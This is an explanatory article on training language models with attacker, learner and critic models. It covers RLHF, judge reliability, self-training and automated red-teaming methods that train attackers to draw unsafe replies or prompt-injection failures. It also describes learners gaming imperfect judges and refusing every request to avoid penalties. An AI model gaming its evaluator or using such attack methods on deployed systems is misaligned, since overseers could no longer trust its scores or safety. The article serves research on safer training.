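# Attacker, learner and critic loops: training language models on machine feedback without full human labels

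## What the attacker, the learner and the critic do

An attacker–learner–critic loop trains a language model on feedback from other models. One model, the attacker, writes queries meant to make a second model, the learner, fail. The learner answers, and a third model, the critic, writes out what is wrong with the answer. A training algorithm then uses the criticism to update the learner and, in some systems, the attacker and the critic. Researchers build such loops because the usual method needs people to compare answers, which is slow and expensive, and not very reliable when answers are hard to check.

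### Training on human comparisons

A language model computes how probable each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is, given the text so far. The probability of a text of T tokens is the product of these predictions:

P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

The model writes by sampling one token at a time. Pre-training fits its next-token predictions to a very large body of text, but that alone does not make it a useful assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a Llama model that had only been pre-trained. Given the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model named George W. Bush and then continued with text about governors, internet gambling law and the calendar. Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller, chosen set of material. In supervised fine-tuning, this material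 consists of example answers that the model learns to reproduce.

Picking the better of two answers is much easier than writing a good one. Reinforcement learning takes advantage of this: the model produces an answer of its own, something returns a number called the reward, and the algorithm makes highly rewarded answers more probable. For open-ended text the number usually comes from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. It learns from preference pairs, each of which holds one query, two answers and a record of which answer won. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, the predicted chance that people prefer A is

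P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 means about an 88% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the scores until the formula gives high probability to the choices people made.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI combined these parts to make InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. The procedure is the standard example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Forty contractors supplied the human judgement. The fine-tuning data covered about 13,000 prompts with example answers, and the reward model was trained on rankings for 33,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning then used 31,000 prompts without human labels, because the reward model scored the outputs in place of the contractors. Labellers preferred the output of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter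 model to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues add that the procedure fits a model to the preferences of their own labellers and researchers, not to any broader notion of "human values".

The comparisons are the expensive part. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. A small contract with a data vendor costs roughly $500,000. The vendor delivers the data in weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer spends the first week on calibration. This delay matters because comparisons help most when they involve outputs from the model being trained, which keeps changing.

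The quality of the labels is harder to establish. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many annotators record opinions they do not hold. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, a large share given that the answers themselves did not change. It is difficult to say whether other datasets are as sensitive to the choice of annotators, because most of the major RLHF papers give no figures for agreement between annotators, according to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026).

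Checking becomes less reliable as the material gets harder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists annotators' preference for fluent wrong answers as a common error in preference data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), models working under human guidance matched a reference set of human labels better than people working alone did, particularly on objective tasks where software tools can verify the answer. These findings don't show that machine feedback is better in general. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while model labels are consistent but biased in the same direction. He expects large training operations to keep buying human data.

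### PPO, GRPO and DPO

Papers on these loops mostly rely on a few training algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used, works by small steps. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer. Let A, the advantage, be how much better the outcome was than expected. PPO maximises

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

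where the clip holds ρ within a small margin ε of 1, so that a good answer earns nothing extra once its probability has risen by that margin. The expectation comes from a value function, an additional copy of the model that predicts the reward still to come. Textbooks often call the value function a "critic". It writes no criticism, and it is a different thing from the critic in these loops.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a value function. The model writes several answers to the same query, and the advantage of each is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, four answers with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 get advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards for that query. This is one good reason to have an attacker, because a learner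 that already answers every query in a fixed set correctly has nothing left to learn from that set.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. A person or an automated judge must still decide which answer in each pair is better. Training then raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes RLHF as a four-step pipeline, of which DPO omits the last two steps.

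### One turn of the loop

Papers also call the attacker a red model, adversary or challenger, and the learner a defender, blue model or solver. A judge is any model or program that assigns a verdict or a score to an answer. A critic gives reasons, often with a verdict.

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. One text reported a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide in young people with type 2 diabetes. At either of two weekly doses, the drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, but it had no effect on body mass index (BMI). A Llama 3.3 model summarised this as a general finding that the drug is effective and safe. The turn below builds on this case to show how the parts fit together. It adds an invented claim about weight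 so that the source flatly contradicts something in the answer.

1. Seed. A program draws a starting point from a stock of tasks, in this case the abstract of the trial and an instruction to summarise it.
2. Query. The attacker turns the seed into a request that is likely to expose a fault. It asks for two plain sentences for parents who want to know whether the drug works, which leaves little room for doses, duration or the comparison group.
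3. Answer. The learner writes that dulaglutide is a safe and effective treatment for young people with type 2 diabetes and helps them lose weight.
4. Critique. The critic compares the answer with the abstract, quotes the words "without an effect on BMI" and points out that they contradict the claim about weight. It adds that the result covers 26 weeks and two doses.
5. Verdict. The critic or a separate judge converts the finding into a number, say 1 for a faithful summary and 0 for one that the source contradicts.
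6. Update. The learner's reward is 0, so training makes that answer less probable. In some systems the learner also writes a revision after reading the critique, and the revision and the first answer form a preference pair. The attacker earns reward for exposing a fault, provided that the request was a fair one. The critic earns reward if the criticism holds up, and that takes a check from outside the critic.

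The quotation makes the last check easier because a simple program can search the abstract for the quoted words. Deciding whether those words contradict the answer still takes judgement.

Overgeneralisation was common in the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested up to March 2025. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instruction, while the Claude models stayed close to the source. Explicitly asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of an overbroad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect, but did not test, that human raters favour confident, widely applicable answers, so RLHF may teach models to overstate. If they are right, more labels of the same kind would not fix the problem, but a critic given the abstract might.

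Systems differ in how they order the updates. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains all three models but updates one at a time, in the order attacker, learner, evaluator. The evaluator only classifies answers as unsafe, bare refusals, or safe and helpful, without explaining what is wrong with them.

### From board games to open-ended language

The idea of improving a model by giving it an opponent comes from games. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, became very strong at chess, shogi and Go through self-play (playing against itself). Nobody had to label its moves, because the rules determined the result of each game and that result was enough to train on.

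Much of the work on these loops for language models dates from 2022. Perez and colleagues used one language model to red-team another, which means attacking it on purpose to find its faults. Saunders and colleagues trained models to write critiques. Anthropic's Constitutional AI had a model criticise and compare answers using a list of written principles. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) had a model produce several rewrites of a draft in response to a written comment, kept the rewrite that best took up the comment, and fine-tuned the model on the results. This method requires a model that can act on criticism, and it worked only with large models. On a test task of removing offensive words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time, while a version with about 350 million parameters succeeded 1% of the time.

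The rules of Go decide who won, but no such rule exists for a summary or for a reply to somebody who asks about a dangerous chemical. Tan and colleagues make this point about safety, where the standard shifts with context and depends heavily on subjective judgement. A model therefore has to act as the judge, and it makes mistakes that the other models can learn to exploit. The learner can succeed by satisfying the judge even when its answers are bad, whereas a Go program has to play well to win.

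In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) treat attack and defence as a zero-sum game, in which one side gains what the other loses. They prove that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, the learner answers every query safely, meaning that the reward model's score is not negative. The theorem therefore does not guarantee safety against any kind of harm that the reward model cannot recognise.

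Language also allows ways of winning that the rules of Go prevent, so designers have to write rules against them into the reward. A learner can avoid giving harmful answers by refusing every request, whereas a Go player who refuses to play loses. Liu and colleagues therefore have the attacker work from harmless seeds as well as harmful ones, and the learner loses reward when it refuses a harmless request. An attacker can also cheat, for instance by asking for a summary of a study without supplying the study.

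### Partial forms, and the people who remain

In the full loop, the attacker, the learner and the critic are all trained. Many systems implement only part of this loop, and papers do not always make clear which part.

Some systems, such as AdvGame in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), train an attacker and a learner under a judge that never changes. *CHASE* (2026) describes a related setup in which a separate reward model scores the attacker's rewrites and the learner trains on the successful ones. The builders don't have to train a critic, but the judge's blind spots remain while the attacker and learner adapt to them. Tan and colleagues give this as their reason for training the evaluator too.

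Other systems, such as Constitutional AI, have a critic and a learner but no attacker, and they draw queries from a fixed set. They are simpler to run, but the training signal fades once the learner can handle those queries, as is clear in GRPO.

A single model can also play several roles. Liu and colleagues use one set of weights for both attacker and learner. They give each role different instructions, hide its reasoning from the other, and score the outcome with a separate reward model. Tan and colleagues mention URPO, a 2025 method in which the model that writes the answers also grades them. Combining roles saves memory and computation, but a model that misreads a study when writing the summary may well misread it again when checking. Lambert also notes that several studies have found that language models favour their own answers when judging.

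Training loops that do without full human labels usually still rely on people. Tan and colleagues claim "near-zero manual annotation", but their loop starts from 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, which they combine with nine rewriting techniques to get 1,800 starting prompts. Experts also checked the 3,000 examples used to measure the evaluator. *CHASE* compares its judge with human annotation on 100 pairs and reports a correlation of 0.841. That is respectable, but 100 pairs is a small sample for validating a judge that scores a whole training run.

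*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) allows a self-improving system to use outside critics, verifiers and reward models, and allows people to start it, as long as the loop then runs without continuing human annotation. The last stage of InstructGPT's training already met the annotation condition in 2022, using a reward model trained on contractors' judgements. A new loop that uses an existing reward model of this kind still relies on the old human labels, including any mistakes in them.

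## Deciding what settles whether an answer is good

Every update in an attacker–learner–critic loop depends on the judge's verdict. Suppose the judge in the dulaglutide example gave high scores to confident summaries instead of faithful ones. The learner would become more confident, the attacker would learn to write requests that draw out cautious answers, and more training would move both further from accuracy. The judge should therefore be chosen before the attacker or the training algorithm.

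An outside check evaluates answers but is not trained in the loop. The learner can still exploit the check's errors, but training cannot change the check to favour the learner's answers.

### Sources of verdicts

Running a program is the most reliable way to check an answer, where the task allows it. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters proposes programs and an interpreter runs them to get the correct outputs, so nobody has to label them. Training on these examples roughly doubled the model's accuracy on a fresh exam. A control run with a matched amount of data did not show that repeating the cycle itself helped, so the gain may come simply from having more correctly labelled examples.

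A proof checker does the same job for mathematics. *JURY-RL* (2026) combines it with voting, choosing a candidate by a vote among the model's own answers and accepting it only if it is proved. A person or program must first translate the problem into formal language, and if the translation is wrong, the proof doesn't show that the answer to the original problem is right. Tests of code have a similar weakness, since a program can pass all of them and still be insecure or unreadable. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* that a model given an accurate error message can still attribute the error to the wrong part of the code, so its critique can be wrong even when the verdict is correct.

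Many tasks have no program that can check an answer but do have a text to compare it with, such as the abstract for the dulaglutide summary. Where the task supplies no such text, a search engine can fetch one, and the verdict then depends on the quality of the page it returns. Ordinary text can also supply the reward directly. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that reward a model for predicting the next part of an unlabelled document. Another method, DuPO, rewards an output from which the model can recover the original input. This suits translation better than summarising, because a good summary leaves things out. Nemotron-CrossThink takes questions and answers on law, physics and social science from the web and makes them multiple-choice, so that a program can compare the chosen option with the stored one. No one labels anything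 for the training run, but people wrote much of the text.

Fixed safety classifiers and reward models can score almost any text with little compute, but they are less reliable on text unlike their training examples. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, warns that reusing stored feedback reduces the evaluation needed but can leave poor coverage as the model changes. An attacker is likely to make this worse, because it earns reward by finding unusual queries. A fixed classifier can also miss faults it wasn't trained to detect. For example, one trained to detect dangerous instructions would probably pass the false claim about weight loss.

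A fixed language model can also produce a score without any preference labels. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, use the average log-probability that a separate model q assigns to each token of the learner's answer:

r(x, y) = (1/T) · Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

An answer gets a high reward if it is predictable to the second model. On open-ended instructions, models trained this way beat their untrained starting versions in 52.5% to 71.4% of comparisons, counting ties as part wins. Another language model judged those comparisons, so they are weaker evidence than human preferences would be. A popular misconception written in fluent prose is also predictable, so this reward may be unsuitable for factual questions.

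People can state what they want in written principles or rubrics (lists of requirements for an answer). Constitutional AI uses general principles, while a rubric for the dulaglutide summary might require it to mention the 26-week limit and the lack of an effect on BMI. People can read and change these rules without collecting new preference data. But a model has to interpret them, and a fault that no rule covers isn't penalized. Narrow requirements are easier to check than broad ones, and RLAC uses an outside validator to check them one at a time.

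Several models can vote, as the expert models in TriPlay-RL do. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority is right 97.2% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 90% of the time and uses three times the compute of one judge. Language models are unlikely to make fully independent mistakes, because many of them learned from much the same text. Tayal and colleagues find that critics with shared biases reach a redundant consensus, and that current debate methods do not consistently beat simpler single-model methods.

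Human labeling is too slow to reward every answer, but people can label a small sample to check how often an automatic judge is wrong. Active learning makes the sample more informative by choosing which items people label. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

### The generation–verification gap

A model can learn from its own verdicts even though the same network produces both the answers and the verdicts. The usual explanation is that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Solving a sudoku takes some search, whereas checking a completed one only means looking for repeated digits.

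Song, Zhang and colleagues gave this idea a formal definition in *Mind the Gap* (2024). Let u(x, y) be the true quality of answer y to query x, and let J(f) be the average quality of the answers that model f writes. The model now scores its own answers, and a filter discards those with low scores or gives them less weight. Call the resulting distribution of answers f_v. The generation–verification gap is

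gap = J(f_v) − J(f)

If the gap is positive, the surviving answers are better on average than the original ones, and training on them can improve the model. If the gap is zero, the model's scores do not help separate good answers from bad ones, however confident they look. Training on the filtered answers does not require u, but measuring the gap does, so a developer still needs some tasks with known answers. Song and colleagues found that a version of the gap grows steadily with the computation used for pre-training.

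Newer experiments also suggest that the model's ability is the limit. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested models on tasks including Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. A model with 4 billion parameters improved itself on puzzles with two or three people, but it could not produce a good enough signal to learn to solve puzzles with six to eight, which would have required correct labels. A 1-billion-parameter Gemma model did not improve by revising its answers. Small models were poor verifiers, and feedback over several turns often led them to replace correct solutions with wrong ones. Models with 12 billion parameters or more came closer to the results of training with correct labels. Other studies report self-improvement in models with only 1.5 or 3 billion parameters, so this threshold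 is not universal.

The gap can also disappear when the model lacks knowledge. Tayal and colleagues point out that internal feedback cannot identify information the model doesn't have, which is a good reason to give critics sources or tools even when the critic and the learner are the same model.

### The arithmetic of an imperfect judge

Suppose a judge catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If 20% of 10,000 answers are bad, it flags 1,800 of the 2,000 bad answers and 400 of the 8,000 good ones, so about 82% of its 2,200 flags are right. After the learner has improved and only 2% of its answers are bad, the same judge flags 180 of 200 bad answers and 490 of 9,800 good ones, so only 27% of its 670 flags are right.

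| Bad answers | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right | Good answers before and after filtering |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% | 80% → 97.4% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% | 95% → 99.4% |
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% | 98% → 99.8% |

The last column gives the generation–verification gap if the model itself acts as this judge. The gap falls from 17.4 percentage points to 1.8 because far fewer bad answers remain to be found, though the judge is no worse at its job. To keep 82% of its flags correct when 2% of answers are bad, the judge would have to flag only about 0.4% of good answers. The calculation probably also overstates the judge's performance, because the faults that survive training are likely to be harder to spot than the early ones.

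In GRPO, false flags can create a learning signal where there should be none. Eight good answers to the same query should all get a reward of 1 and an advantage of zero. If the judge's errors are independent, there is a 34% chance that it flags at least one of them. When it flags exactly one, that answer gets an advantage of about −2.6, and training makes it less probable.

How much this matters depends on whether the errors have a common pattern. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) compared training on majority votes with training on verified answers. Errors that pushed the model in unrelated directions averaged out once the batch was large enough, even when the labels were often wrong, but no batch size removed the bias from errors that pushed in the same direction. The same reasoning should hold for other judges. The 490 false flags mostly waste computation if they fall on unrelated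 answers, but if they fall mainly on short answers, the learner will start to write long ones.

An attacker helps by making failures common again. If it finds fair queries on which the learner fails 20% of the time, 82% of the flags are correct, provided the judge is as accurate on those queries as on the old ones. A second judge can also help. If both judges must flag an answer and their errors are independent, they catch 162 of the 200 bad answers in the 2% case and wrongly flag about 25 good ones, so 87% of joint flags are correct. If the judges make identical errors, the share stays at 27%.

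Estimating any of these figures requires trusted labels. Suppose people label 100 answers as good and the judge flags five of them. The estimated false-flag rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. If 2% of answers are bad, the share of flags that are right could be anywhere from 14% to 53%. A hundred labels are enough to identify a very poor judge, but too few to show that a judge is accurate enough for a strong learner.

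### Learning from internal signals alone

Some methods use internal rewards, with no outside check. In an analysis restricted to tasks with verifiable answers, He and colleagues divide these rewards into two kinds. Certainty-based methods reward answers to which the model assigns high probability. Ensemble-based methods sample many answers to one question and reward agreement. In the simplest version, majority voting, an answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise.

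Early results from training without correct labels were strong. In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (2024), the share of votes for an answer had a correlation of 0.8 with accuracy. Two rounds of training without correct labels came within 1 percentage point of training with them on two mathematics benchmarks. On the harder benchmark, MATH, only about a quarter of the training problems produced a clear majority, so the method had to generate more problems. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* cites TTRL, which uses majority votes as rewards and raised the majority-vote accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model from 66.4% to 85.2% on MATH-500. The method in *First SFT, Second RL, Third UPT* raised the accuracy of a Qwen model that reads images from 66.3% to 72.9% on MathVista, again without correct labels.

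He and colleagues show mathematically that such methods all sharpen the distribution that the model starts with. Suppose a model answers 12 to a problem in 60% of its samples and 15 in the rest. Majority voting rewards 12, so training moves the model towards answering 12 every time, whether or not 12 is correct. Sharpening helps if the model's confidence tends to match correctness. In the experiments, internal rewards first improved performance and then damaged it, and when the collapse came depended more on the starting model than on engineering choices. The exception was training on very small datasets, which avoided collapse even when all the initial majority answers were wrong.

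Sharpening can raise a score considerably without teaching the model to solve new kinds of problems. *Phantom Gains* (2026) tested this on problems the starting model almost never solved. Self-training brought 0 to 2 of them within reach, depending on the run, while training on answers from an external teacher brought 8 to 11. The votes were about 77% correct in the first round, so the signal was not useless overall. On problems the starting model had never solved, no self-trained model got more than one sample in 128 right. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) reaches the compatible conclusion that weak self-training amplifies structure already present in the pre-trained model.

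Using the learner's own majority vote to judge answers is awkward in a loop with an attacker, because the attacker looks for queries that the learner gets wrong, and the vote is least trustworthy on those queries. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that majority voting hurts small models on most hard science problems, even without any training on the votes.

Reviews from 2026 are similarly cautious. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* notes that some gains from confidence-based rewards may come from data contamination, where the model has already seen the test material in training. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* points out that many self-trained evaluators still start with supervised training, human-written prompts or a judging format designed by people. Tayal and colleagues find that self-correction gets worse when the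 critic shares the blind spots of the model it criticises.

He and colleagues find preliminary evidence that rewards based on the difference between producing and checking answers can sustain improvement without the same collapse. Internal agreement looks useful for short runs on material the model has already partly learned. A long run against an attacker needs evidence other than internal agreement, and the table shows what each source of evidence can provide.

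| Type of check | Human input that remains | What it misses | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program or proof checker | Tests, or a formal statement of the problem | Qualities outside the tests; mistranslated problems | Code, mathematics, logic puzzles |
| Comparison with a reference | Source texts or stored answers | Errors in the source; facts it omits | Summaries, translation, factual questions |
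| Fixed classifier or reward model | Old labels | Faults unlike those in its training data | Known kinds of harm, general preferences |
| Principles or rubric read by a model | The written rules | Faults without a rule; misread rules | Open-ended answers with requirements that people can state |
| Votes among different models | Choice of models and instructions | Errors that the models share | Tasks on which the models fail differently |
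| Small set of human labels | The labels themselves | Rare faults; errors common to the annotators | Measuring and correcting an automatic judge |
| The model's own votes or confidence | Usually the questions and answer format | Its own confident mistakes; missing knowledge | Short runs on tasks it already often solves |

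## Generating queries that expose the learner's faults

Even with an accurate judge, GRPO learns nothing from a query whose answers all get the same score. If the learner fails a query with probability p and the algorithm samples k answers, the chance that all of them get the same score is

pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ

When the learner answers each query eight times, a group of answers is uniform if all eight pass or all eight fail. If the learner fails a query 30% of the time, only about 6% of groups are uniform. If it fails 2% of the time, about 85% are uniform, nearly always because all eight answers passed. A set of 1,000 queries with a 2% failure rate would give a signal on about 150 of them, but the trainer would still have to generate and judge 8,000 answers. Larger groups would help but take much more computation, since at that failure rate it takes 35 answers to get an even chance of seeing a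 failure.

The learner therefore learns less and less from a fixed prompt set as it improves. In *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) even say that learning stops once the model has saturated on the set. Harder queries help only up to a point, because the formula is symmetrical and a query that the learner fails 98% of the time is as uninformative as one that it passes 98% of the time. An attacker rewarded only for the learner's failures will tend to produce queries that are too hard to be useful.

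### From seed to query

Attackers differ in detail, but many follow roughly the same procedure. For the dulaglutide summary it might go like this:

1. A program picks a seed, in this case the abstract of the trial and an instruction to summarise it.
2. The attacker rewrites the instruction in several ways, for instance as a request for a headline or for two sentences addressed to parents.
3. A program or another model checks that each version still asks for a summary of the trial, and that the abstract contains what a good answer would need.
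4. The learner answers each version several times, and the judge scores the answers.
5. A program compares each version with earlier queries and lowers the reward for near copies.

The rewards then train the attacker through an algorithm such as PPO, or the trainer pairs successful queries with unsuccessful ones and uses DPO.

The choice of seeds limits what the attacker can find. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, used a language model to produce thousands of specific goals for the attacker, each with its own yes-or-no question for grading the learner's answer. These questions made it possible to train attackers on prompt injection, where an instruction hidden in a web page or other outside material diverts the model from what the user wanted. No general classifier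 can recognise that fault, because a reply in French may be what one user requested but a sign of a successful attack on another.

A program can also learn which seeds to use. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* describes a system from Capital One that draws on about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 attack tactics, which allow more than 8 trillion combinations. A network with about 2,200 parameters predicts which combinations will work and updates after every trial. In runs of 10,000 trials against three open-weight models, the system succeeded more than twice as often as random combination. The successful attacks fell into categories that the source collection already covered, so the network seems to have found known weaknesses faster rather than discovering new ones.

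### What the attacker earns

Let s be the seed, x the attacker's query, y₁ to yₖ the learner's answers and H the collection of earlier queries. An embedding φ turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings, cos, is 1 when they point in the same direction. The usual reward terms are then

success(x) = (1/k) · Σ fail(yᵢ)

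faithfulness(x) = cos(φ(x), φ(s))

n-gram novelty(x) = −Σₙ overlapₙ(x, H)

embedding novelty(x) = 1 − max cos(φ(x), φ(x′)), over all x′ in H

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. "Write two sentences for parents about this drug" contains seven two-word runs and shares four of them with "Write two sentences for patients about this trial". It shares none with "Explain briefly to mothers and fathers what this medicine does", though the two requests mean almost the same thing. Comparing embeddings should detect the paraphrase, but it can miss a small change that matters, such as "include the doses" becoming "leave out the doses", so a high faithfulness score doesn't guarantee that the intent is unchanged.

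Leaving out any of these terms causes a different problem. Without the success term, the attacker writes varied queries that the learner handles easily. Without faithfulness, it can switch from summaries to a task the learner does worse, such as arithmetic. Without a novelty term, it repeats whatever worked first. N-gram novelty alone lets it paraphrase earlier queries, while embedding novelty alone may let it keep one sentence pattern and change the topic.

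Beutel and colleagues multiply success, similarity to the seed, novelty and a length term, so that the attacker can't make up for neglecting one by doing very well on another. For example, a query that scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for faithfulness has the same average as one that scores 0.5 for both, but its product is 0.09 instead of 0.25.

### Finding more than one fault

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher model as both the attacker and the chatbot under attack. A smaller classifier judged whether the chatbot's replies were offensive. With no training for the task, the attacker wrote 500,000 questions by continuing a list of things to ask somebody. Of these, 3.7% drew an offensive reply, which gave 18,444 failures without anybody writing a test by hand.

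Reinforcement learning raised the rate of offensive replies to over 40%, but 78% of the resulting questions contained the word "invisible". The attacker had found one successful question and kept rewording it. Perez and colleagues had tried to prevent this with a KL penalty, which lowers the attacker's reward as its word probabilities move away from those of its starting model. A stronger penalty produced questions about as difficult and varied as those of paid human adversaries, but they drew fewer offensive replies.

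Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, argue that a KL penalty keeps the attacker close to its starting point but gives it no reason to try anything new. They kept the penalty and added both kinds of novelty reward, plus an entropy bonus that rewards the attacker for less predictable word choices. Their attacker was a 137-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards.

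When the target's task was to continue film reviews, this attacker drew about as many toxic replies as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and its queries were much more varied. Against two instruction-following models, its queries were more varied and also drew toxic replies more often. The entropy bonus on its own had little effect, and sampling at a higher temperature, which makes word choice more random, didn't reach the same diversity. Rewarding variety in the target's replies also failed to diversify the queries, because the same query can draw many different replies.

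Novelty rewards need careful tuning and may weaken over a long run. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that rewards which compare new queries with old ones encourage diversity at first but become less effective as training continues. The paper does not establish how general this is, but averaging may be one cause. If a program averages similarity over 10,000 earlier queries, an exact copy of one of them barely changes the average. Taking the maximum similarity, as in the formula above, detects the copy.

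Beutel and colleagues avoid the long history by having the attacker make several attempts at the same goal. Its input includes its earlier attempts and whether they worked, and from the second attempt onwards it is rewarded for differing from them. One version compares only style. It finds the directions in the embedding space that describe the goals in a batch, removes them from each query's embedding and compares what remains, so the attacker gets little reward for putting a new topic into an old template.

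They trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo, three times for each method. The table gives average results for attempts to draw out unsafe content. Higher diversity scores mean more varied queries.

| Attacker | Success rate | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One example in the prompt, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning for success | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
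| Curiosity rewards | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Generated goals, one attempt | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Generated goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Several attempts, style reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The generated goals accounted for much of the improvement, raising overall diversity from 0.02 to 0.11 while success fell by only 7 percentage points. Allowing several attempts and adding the style reward then increased variety further but lowered success somewhat. The comparison with curiosity rewards is less certain because their success rate varied greatly between runs. The diversity scores also call for some caution, since Beutel and colleagues found that the curiosity attacker's queries looked fairly uniform to a human reader despite a seemingly high score.

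Even a diverse attacker doesn't replace people. Perez and colleagues found that 36% of the questions from human adversaries were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% for the reinforcement-learning attackers and 2.3% for the untrained one, so people and models were evidently probing different weaknesses.

### Attackers that keep up with the learner

An attacker that never changes eventually works like a fixed set of prompts. In *SEAS*, Diao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly this happens by keeping every version of the attacker and learner over three rounds of training. Both models started from Llama-3-8B. In each round, the attacker received 5,000 sets of three example prompts of the same type and wrote five new queries for each set. The learner answered every query five times, and a fixed safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, labelled the resulting 125,000 answers.

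These labels produced training pairs for both models. The attacker was trained to prefer queries that had drawn an unsafe answer over queries that had not, while the learner was trained to prefer a safe answer over an unsafe answer to the same query. The attacker trained on about 4,800 pairs per round. The learner trained on 2,000, mixed with 7,000 to 14,000 pairs of ordinary material to preserve its general ability.

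The first attacker's success rate fell from 54.89% against the untrained learner to 3.12% against the final one, but the third-round attacker still succeeded against the final learner 73.97% of the time. The learner's failure rate on a fixed test set fell from 62.20% to 7.00%, which would have made the problem look nearly solved. Some of the third-round attacker's successes may be mistakes by the classifier that helped train it, but mistakes would have to be very common to explain the whole difference.

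The figures also show why retraining the attacker is worthwhile. The learner needs both a safe and an unsafe answer to the same query, so a group of answers that are all safe or all unsafe is useless, as it is in GRPO. With five answers per query, at most about 15% of the first attacker's queries could yield a usable pair against the final learner, compared with up to 78% of the newest attacker's. The real shares are probably lower because some queries are much harder than others.

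Safety training of this kind did not consistently improve the learner's general ability. The full method raised its score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 4.6 to 13.3, but a model trained on the ordinary material alone scored 13.4. On MT-Bench, which tests conversations over several turns, the full method scored 7.447 and the model trained on the ordinary material alone scored 6.063.

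### Queries on which helpfulness can improve

The faults need not involve safety. The dulaglutide summary is inaccurate, not dangerous, and an attacker could also look for requests that the learner answers vaguely or incompletely. Ye and colleagues built *eva* to improve ordinary helpfulness. Its attacker, called the "creator", looks for prompts that the learner could answer better.

The creator works in three steps. It estimates how informative each existing prompt is, samples prompts in proportion to that estimate and has a language model write variations on the chosen ones. To make the estimate, the learner writes several answers and a fixed reward model scores them. When the creator builds a new prompt set after each full round of training, it uses the gap between the best and the worst score:

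info(x) = max r(x, y) − min r(x, y)

When prompts change during training, a prompt's value is the best score minus the average score, instead of the best minus the worst. If answers are scored 0 or 1, a prompt with one good answer in eight has a value of 0.875, and a prompt with seven has a value of 0.125. If all eight answers get the same score, the value is zero. The creator therefore favours prompts that the learner answers well only occasionally.

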